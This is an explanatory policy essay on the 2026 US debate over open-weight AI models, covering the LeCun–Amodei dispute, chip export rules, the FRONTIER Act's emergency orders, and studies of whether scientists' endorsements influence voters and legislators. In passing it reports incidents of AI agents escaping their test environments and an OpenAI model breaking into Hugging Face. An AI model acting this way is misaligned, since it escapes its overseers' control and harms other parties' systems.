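Only organisations signed the letter, so the three scientists could not have signed as individuals. LeCun's AMI Labs did not sign, and neither did LawZero or Mila, the institutes associated with Bengio. AMI's nationality can't explain its absence, because the French company Mistral signed on the first day. LeCun had just told the United Nations that American dominance was part of the problem, so perhaps a letter about American leadership did not appeal to him.

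### Anthropic's answer

In a reply published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, whom the ban is unlikely to cover. He said it also would not stop the Chinese government from training a powerful model in secret and giving it only to the army.

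He wanted three other things: for the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, for it to act against industrial-scale distillation, and for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to pass through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing the years it can take to defend against a new virus.

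This is not a call to outlaw open models, but Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. As under SB 1047, the publisher of an open model could not rely on filters and monitoring to fix a failure, so mandatory testing could block the open release of a model that it would allow as a closed one.

The reports of private lobbying are harder to assess. Amodei openly supports measures that would hurt Chinese developers, so the claim that Anthropic pushed for restrictions on its Chinese rivals does not contradict his denial. The claim about repeated proposals for a ban would contradict it, but that claim came from an anonymous source who did not name Anthropic.

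### "Medieval obscurantism"

LeCun was not persuaded. He called Amodei "deluded" in an interview published on 1 October, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he also blamed the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test software. He may well be right, but his diagnosis also supports requiring better sandboxes, which is roughly what supporters of safety laws want.

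On 22 November he went further, accusing Amodei on X of "hyping the dangers" ever since GPT-2 in order to get open models outlawed and keep control himself. He called this a new form of medieval obscurantism. Faisal reported that he also called effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation and has long worried about AI, "a messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic".

LeCun was responding to an old video. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha, traced it to the Senate Judiciary hearing of 25 July 2023, where Bengio proposed licensing. Amodei said there that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but that a model released in an uncontrolled way is "entirely out of your hands". That is true, and LeCun has not disputed it. Amodei also conceded at the hearing that existing open models posed limited risks,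 which would be an odd thing to say if he were trying to get them banned.

The reference to GPT-2 is fairer. OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead research, released the model in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Guancha reports that Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of the model's output. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and a smaller version that OpenAI had already published scored 6.72, so holding back the larger one had prevented very little. But OpenAI did eventually publish the full version, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to make open models illegal.

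LeCun's charge is therefore only partly supported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden cheaper rivals, and it had sold shares to the public only days before his post. But LeCun offered no evidence that Amodei's fears were insincere, and Amodei's stated policy is not the one LeCun attributes to him. By 25 November Amodei had not replied in public.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2026

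In July the Trump administration was considering whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models, whereas Hinton had asked governments to stop companies from releasing the weights of large models. A ban on use would not address the danger Hinton describes, because any criminal could still download the weights from the internet. Banning their release would, but after Kimi K3 it would achieve much less without a treaty that included China. Hinton is not known to have withdrawn his proposal.

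Bengio's position also appears unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, says open-weight models benefit research and people with few resources, but warns that developers lose control over the models they publish. Amodei's position is the closest to Bengio's in the July argument, since both would let developers publish most models but require the most capable ones to pass a test first. However, Bengio has long wanted a public authority to define what counts as dangerous, and Amodei did not say who should run the tests or set the pass mark.

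### A familiar coalition with a different opponent

The argument had changed more than the companies on the open side. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta and IBM, which had all fought SB 1047, were among the first 25 signatories in 2026, as were Mozilla and Hugging Face, which had criticised the bill more gently. Google and OpenAI had also opposed the bill. Anthropic, the one leading lab that had said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, again stood apart.

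In 2024 these companies were resisting a state senator, a few advocacy groups, and Hinton and Bengio. In 2026 they also faced officials who feared China. The two groups want different things. SB 1047 would have imposed the same duties on a dangerous model whether it was American or Chinese. A blacklist of Chinese developers would restrict models by origin regardless of danger, so it would cover a harmless translation model from Shanghai but not a dangerous model from San Francisco.

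The new opponent also made openness more awkward to defend. In 2024 its defenders could cite start-ups building on Llama. By 2026 many of those start-ups were building on Chinese models, and the signatories dealt with this by not mentioning China. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was also using the same language about openness by then, which Fortune (2026) called "a genuine problem" for the coalition's message. This was less awkward for LeCun. When the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in 2025, he said that open source was catching up with closed source, and that the story was not about China and America.

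LeCun's argument about concentrated power won more support in Washington than it had in Sacramento. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in August that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. But Sacks and Nvidia were much closer to the White House than LeCun was, and there is no sign that officials got the idea from him.

### What the government had restricted by December 2026

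In August the White House completed a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It did not plan to publish the document, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported an explicit statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The administration also held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of officials had approved the additions (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the administration had still not listed Chinese model developers over distillation.

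| Measure | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, 12 June | Foreigners' access to two closed Anthropic models | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| White House framework, August | Closed models before release | Voluntary |
| Entity List proposal | DeepSeek and other Chinese firms | Held back |
| Bills on government purchasing | Chinese models in federal systems | Before Congress in October |
| Commerce rule, 19 November | Advanced chips, including remote use by Chinese companies | In force |

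The November rule mattered most for Chinese open models. Chinese companies had been avoiding limits on chip exports by renting computing in other countries. Under the new rule, data centres need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

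The rule is close to the first of Amodei's three requests, and it applies where governments still have some control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) had argued in September that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The rule may delay the next Kimi model, but it does not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights or an American company from downloading them.

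## 2026: the federal frontier AI bills and the call for an international regulator

The restrictions on chips and Chinese companies came from the executive branch, while Congress was working on rules for frontier developers in general. By the autumn of 2026, members of both parties were proposing to let officials block a model's release without first going to court, a power that Scott Wiener had left out of SB 1047.

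### From a broad draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered subjects from AI lessons in schools to liquid cooling for data centres. Its part on frontier models borrowed heavily from the state laws, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike those laws, it entirely exempted developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out.

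Government-licensed private bodies would audit developers, and violations could cost $1 million each. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime". The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. A safety group objected that this bargain did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

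On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
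| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Have a licensed verifier assess its safeguards at least every six months |

Counting development spending brings in some well-funded companies that fall below the $500 million revenue line in California and New York. But a laboratory with billions in funding and no product would still have only the basic duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

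Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a large developer has kept to its own framework, while a verifier judges whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. Precautions meet that standard if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This arrangement resembles California's SB 813, which Hinton and Bengio supported in 2025, but the federal version is compulsory for the biggest companies.

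The bill lets a company choose its own verifier, which is also SB 813's main weakness. The government can withdraw a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which gives verifiers some reason to be strict. But nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The company must answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill doesn't directly require it to follow them. The Under Secretary could require that by regulation.

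The bill creates no new right to sue developers. It preserves generally applicable state laws, so a victim could presumably still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In October Trahan published a separate bill on liability.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore give Bengio a version of most of what he had asked the Senate for in 2023, except the licences.

### What the publisher of an open model would owe

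Under the FRONTIER Act, no official has to approve a release. A large developer must register before it develops or deploys a frontier model, but registration means filing a form about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. As under SB 53, publishing the weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish its report on the model before or with the weights.

A company might instead sell access to a model first and publish the weights a few months later. The bill suits this kind of staged release well. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a possible "substantial modification", and the company must issue a new report if publishing the weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

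A start-up that trained the $150 million open model from the earlier SB 1047 example, and spent little else on AI, would fall into the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. It would have to file a report at release and give prompt notice of serious incidents, but it would not need a framework, audit or verifier. The Act's penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, whereas a developer that small faces no civil penalty under California's SB 53 for ignoring its duties. A report filed 15 days late could therefore cost the start-up $15 million, as much as the maximum for a first violation under SB 1047.

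A company of Meta's size would also need a verifier, which could matter more than any fine. The verifier would have to weigh the benefits of open weights against risks the company couldn't monitor or correct after publication. A cautious verifier might judge an open release differently from a closed release of the same model.

Two changes between June and July affected open models in opposite directions. The June draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Outsiders can strip the safeguards from an open model for little money, so its publisher might have had to report incidents indefinitely. The July text dropped that clause but added help with cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks, and hacking is the field in which open models have come closest to matching closed ones.

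### The power to stop a model

In July the sponsors added a section on emergency orders, which the June draft had lacked. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, lasting at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

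The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model qualifies as soon as that chance exists, even if any attack is years away. The company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, but courts can't review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims. Anyone who shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power has reason to worry about how a Secretary with friends in the industry would use those 45 days.

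The bill would also limit the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models without a prior hearing. The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a similar cutoff if officials gave a different reason, but it would give companies a ground for challenging it.

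An order can forbid an open-weight release only if it is issued before the weights are published. A provisional order followed by one final order would delay the release by up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to the shortest lag Britain's AI Security Institute found between closed models and open ones with similar cyber capabilities. If nobody renewed the order, a foreign developer might publish an equivalent model at about the time the order expired.

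An order issued after publication can do much less. It would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. That might include a website that keeps hosting the files for the developer, though apparently not someone with no connection to the developer who has already downloaded the weights.

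The Secretary may also find out too late, because a developer can publish its report at the same time as the weights, and a developer in the lowest tier has no verifier to give a warning beforehand. The bill would handle this better if it required developers to send the government their report some weeks before an open release, and exempted models that had shown no dangerous capabilities.

A simpler bill appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, though a shutdown couldn't reach downloaded copies. The kill switch had been the opponents' most effective argument against SB 1047, but by 2026 it was a selling point. Brett Guthrie, the Republican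 chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue".

### The states' laws and Hinton's talk in Chicago

The FRONTIER Act would ban states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the ban targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The ban covers a narrower range of subjects than the one in the June draft and has no expiry date.

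As introduced, the bill would override the state laws at once but give large developers a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The public could lose the state protections before the federal ones began.

The bill didn't protect whistleblowers either, although the June draft had included a section on this. Hinton and Bengio had cited whistleblower protection in their case for SB 1047. State whistleblower rules would probably survive, since the override doesn't mention employees.

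A state duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047 might also survive, because it concerns how carefully a company behaves, which is not one of the three overridden subjects. Companies would surely dispute this reading and point to another clause suggesting that states should not regulate how developers train and release models.

That July, Hinton spoke in Chicago at a conference of state legislators, whose powers were at stake. He argued for requiring developers to build good behaviour into their systems. Such a requirement goes further than the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, which mostly require companies to describe and check their precautions. It is also hard to write into a statute, because nobody can yet verify that a model will behave well in situations its developer didn't test.

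The proposal depends on keeping the weights of large models private, which Hinton has also proposed. Otherwise a developer could fully obey such a law and publish the weights, and other people could remove the good behaviour within days.

### The SAFE AI Act and open weights

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because it overrode state laws. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California said they disliked it for that reason. They and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of an alternative on 19 November.

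*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, described a proposal for safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. Officials would have "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". States could pass stronger laws, and Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

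The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act proposed no ban on publishing model weights and no licence for doing so. Their announcement doesn't support a claim, circulated in December, that the act would end the release of open weights. Jacobs described the emergency power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and most open models would be far less dangerous than that.

A safety law could still end the open release of frontier models without mentioning it. It might require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, or hold the developer responsible for what others do with modified versions. Early drafts of SB 1047 raised both fears, and Wiener largely removed the first by amending the bill. An argument that the SAFE AI Act would have this effect needs to rest on the act's definitions of deployment, modification and control, not on a general objection to emergency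 powers.

### Other proposals and where they stood

Senate negotiators were also working on a bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A duty of care would restore the part of SB 1047 that Newsom's and Hochul's compromises had left out. It would also raise again the question of how the publisher of an open model can show that it was careful about changes it couldn't control. Hashim and Irwin described a reported bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, probably the same one, as far from a deal.

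Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than under existing law. This assessment is awkward for Anthropic, but it also weighs against LeCun's theory that the company wants governments to outlaw its open competitors, because a company with that plan would be unlikely to weaken the government's power to block releases.

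| Proposal | Power to stop a model | State laws | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | None in the June draft | Overridden for three years | Frontier provisions reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incidents | Referred to two House committees in July |
| Senate draft | Yes | Overridden | Under negotiation in the autumn |
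| SAFE AI Act | Yes, for serious and immediate danger | Free to go further | Outline released in November |

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill after its referral to committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Guthrie endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act in October, and some Democrats feared that Republicans would push a bill through after the November elections. Hashim expected nothing to pass in 2026.

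### From self-assessment to emergency orders

In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio and their co-signatories recommended SB 1047 partly because it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Two years later, Republicans and Democrats were competing over how an official should be able to shut down a model. Bengio had already asked for licensing in 2023, and he and Hinton had supported SB 1047 because it seemed achievable, so the two scientists had not simply become more radical in the meantime.

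The new bills are stricter than SB 1047 in some ways and looser in others. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban, so a company that recklessly released a model would break no federal prohibition unless the Secretary had already intervened. The Act therefore relies on an official noticing the danger in time, rather than on the developer's judgement and the threat of a lawsuit, as SB 1047 did.

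Incidents seem to have influenced legislators more than famous names did. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support for the FRONTIER Act by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Jacobs complained in November of models that "hack other companies' systems".

Neither group of sponsors mentioned Hinton, Bengio or LeCun when announcing its bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, thanking unnamed "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". Beyer referred to a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Wiener's office, by contrast, had mentioned the "godfathers of AI" in its press releases. The announcements don't show what the three men thought of the bills.

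LeCun's principles conflict with all of these proposals, which regulate models rather than their uses. Bengio's are closest to the bills with outside verification, although by October he seemed to have little faith in the companies that verifiers would check. "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies," he told AI workers in an article that Hashim and Irwin's newsletter featured. If many of them took that advice, fewer people inside the companies could report what an auditor missed.

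### Superintelligence and an international regulator

In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that went much further than any of the main bills. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

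Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up the same goal in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hashim called it a radical position, but one that was gaining traction. People who signed the statement don't necessarily support the bill. Unlike a petition, a law has to specify how officials would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it.

LeCun rejects the reason for such a ban. Forlini reported on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. For someone who believes that, slowing down AI sacrifices its benefits for no gain. But his confidence about extinction doesn't rebut the case for the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

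That month Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator that would track failures to contain AI systems. In 2023 Bengio had proposed a UN agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. By 2026 he could cite AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

Other countries would learn little about such failures from national reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, and Congress would receive only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. A hospital in Kenya would get no warning from either that an escaped agent might attack its systems. An international body could pass on warnings if governments agreed to share what companies had told them.

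Open-weight models strengthen the case for an international body but also make its work harder. An American emergency order can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, and neither could a regulator that only tracked failures. To prevent publication, governments, including China's, would have to agree on which models nobody may publish.

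## Whether endorsements by scientists move lawmakers and voters

Since 2023, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have lent their names to letters, petitions and press releases, hoping to influence governments. No study isolates the effect of any of the three on a bill. But researchers have tested whether warnings of catastrophe change people's minds, whether it matters who gives the warning, and whether politicians act on research.

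### Warnings of catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five headlines about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

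Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, which counts against the common complaint that warnings like Hinton's distract the public from those harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

People can believe in a danger without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that job losses and harm to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. On these results, Hinton and Bengio have put much of their public effort into the subject least likely to make voters call their representatives.

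People new to the subject may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts 20% lowered theirs and nobody raised it. The attendees were self-selected and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. Still, the pattern suggests that a warning would influence a legislator new to AI risk more than one who had already spent a summer being lobbied about it.

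### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risk, showed each of seven articles and videos to a separate group of 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. One item was a Fox News article about Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. By the Observatory's measure, about 30% of the article's readers became more aware of the risk, compared with 48% of those who watched Stuart Russell on CNN and 52% of those who read an article in *The Economist*.

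This is poor evidence that Hinton is unpersuasive. Only 55% of the people who read the Fox article said they trusted Fox News, while more than 80% trusted CNN or *The Economist*. With 50 people in each group, the gap between Hinton and Russell could also be due to chance. A campaigner commenting on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* nevertheless concluded from research like this that a leading AI professor on a trusted channel works best, and advised getting Hinton, Bengio and Russell into the biggest media outlets possible. The results fit the advice about trusted channels better than the advice about professors.

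In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American participants to read about AI's environmental harms or benefits, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. Reading about the harms raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, interest in AI-enabled fridges. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so the contrast between the two was mild.

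Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told some participants that a human policy expert had written the arguments, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

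Warnings from named company executives were little more persuasive in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups where people rated messages as they heard them. In July 2026, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI's model breaking into Hugging Face, which they found much more persuasive. They also rewrote other parts of the script and don't report the number of participants, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident alone. In Congress, sponsors of the 2026 bills likewise cited incidents rather than scientists.

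None of these experiments compared Hinton with LeCun. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, found that university AI researchers were among the most trusted guides on AI safety, though one in five respondents trusted nobody. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all university professors, so a voter who trusts professors still has to decide which of them to believe.

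### When scientists take sides

An endorsement can also damage the endorser. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how people responded to learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

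Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message. The share who asked for a *Nature* article on vaccines fell from 37% to about 23%. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* barely rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's mind about the candidates.

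Supporting a bill is less partisan than supporting a candidate and seems less risky. Zhang contrasts the result with an experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, who showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. In most cases, advocating policies did little or no harm to the scientist's credibility.

AI is also less partisan than COVID-19 was. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans' views of AI scientists were less favourable than their views of climate scientists, but also less politicised. Hinton and Bengio probably lost little credibility by backing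 SB 1047, but they would risk more by campaigning for its author in an election.

### Agreement and open disagreement

Climate researchers have spent years testing whether telling people that scientists agree changes their views. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate corrected their estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation. It raised their own belief in climate change by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

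Disagreement among scientists may have more influence. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in a 2014 survey experiment that even modest dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. The psychologist Derek Koehler showed in 2016 how reporting can make dissent look larger than it is. He told participants exactly how many experts were on each side of various questions, and also gave some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions where the experts largely agreed and questions where they were split.

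An article that quotes Hinton for a bill and LeCun against it has the same form as Koehler's paired comments. The reader learns that two Turing laureates disagree but not how many researchers agree with each of them. Nobody can correct this impression by citing a consensus, as they can with the 97% consensus on climate change, because AI researchers disagree about the danger. LeCun may therefore have needed to persuade fewer people than Hinton did, since an eminent opponent can weaken a bill's scientific support just by saying publicly that he is unconvinced.

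### What politicians do with research

Persuading voters may not be enough to pass a law. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In the poll, 65% wanted a mandatory government safety review for advanced models and 22% preferred a voluntary one. The question didn't mention any scientists. SB 1047 had similar support in the fairest poll on it, but Newsom vetoed it. An endorsement that added a few points to an existing majority is unlikely to have changed his decision.

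The best experiment on legislators and AI measured their interest rather than their votes. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails contained expert information, others told a story, and control emails gave only background on the think tank. Compared with the control group, offices clicked links or signed up for a webinar 28% more often when they received expert information and 34% more often when they received a story. For every 100 offices that would have responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the one with expert information.

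*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) explains that one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive, which again suggests that outside advice matters most early on. Legislatures with full-time members and large staffs, such as California's, also responded more. But the emails didn't feature a famous scientist or ask anyone to support a bill.

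Research can change policy when it answers a practical question. In experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and well tested, and SB 1047 was none of these. The mayors also received findings, whereas Hinton, Bengio and their co-signatories mainly offered a judgement in their August 2024 letter.

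### Information, cover and attention

An endorsement could influence a bill by informing legislators, by giving them cover for a choice they have already made, or by attracting attention. These mechanisms predict different things:

| Mechanism | What an endorsement should do | Effect of a famous opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Change the positions of undecided legislators, mostly early on | Weakens or cancels it |
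| Cover | Leave positions alone but give politicians someone to quote | Gives the other side someone to quote too |
| Attention | Increase coverage and awareness of the bill, without favouring either side | Strengthens it |

A legislator learns more from a surprising endorsement than from a predictable one. Suppose she thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad. Hinton, who worries a great deal about AI, would have a 95% chance of endorsing it if it were good and an 80% chance if it were bad. His support should raise her confidence that the bill is good only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. An employee of a company that opposes the bill might have a 10% chance of publicly supporting it if it were good and a 2% chance if it were bad. That employee's support should raise her confidence from 50% to 83%. If LeCun's opposition is as predictable as Hinton's support, and she treats their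 judgements as independent, the two cancel out and she is back at 50%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the 37 employees who contradicted their own companies over SB 1047 may have been more informative than Hinton or LeCun.

Zhang's results fit this reasoning. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden reduced trust in the journal two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. By 2025, few people would have been surprised that Hinton and Bengio supported an AI safety bill.

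A politician who wants political cover looks for an expert who already agrees with her, so the expert's reputation matters more than the arguments. Pelosi and Newsom's use of Fei-Fei Li is consistent with this, as is Wiener's use of Hinton and Bengio. But a politician whom Li had persuaded would also have quoted her, so a quotation alone doesn't show whether an expert changed a politician's mind or only provided cover. Cover can still affect the outcome if a politician would otherwise have been afraid to act.

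Reporters like to cover quarrels between well-known people, and the feud between the AI "godfathers" gave them one. But scientists still compete with executives for press attention. CARMA, a media-analysis company, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators quoted on AI, although they were among the least trusted sources and academics were the most trusted.

Public awareness of the risk of extinction from AI hasn't closely followed the scientists' interventions. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction, 12% mentioned AI in April 2023 and 15% a year later. Between those surveys, Hinton left Google, and he and Bengio signed the statement on extinction. The figure reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group tentatively attributes this rise to more capable AI, incidents with rogue agents over the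 summer, and press coverage of both. The samples were only about 300 people, so the small rise in the first year may not be real, but the later one is too large to be chance.

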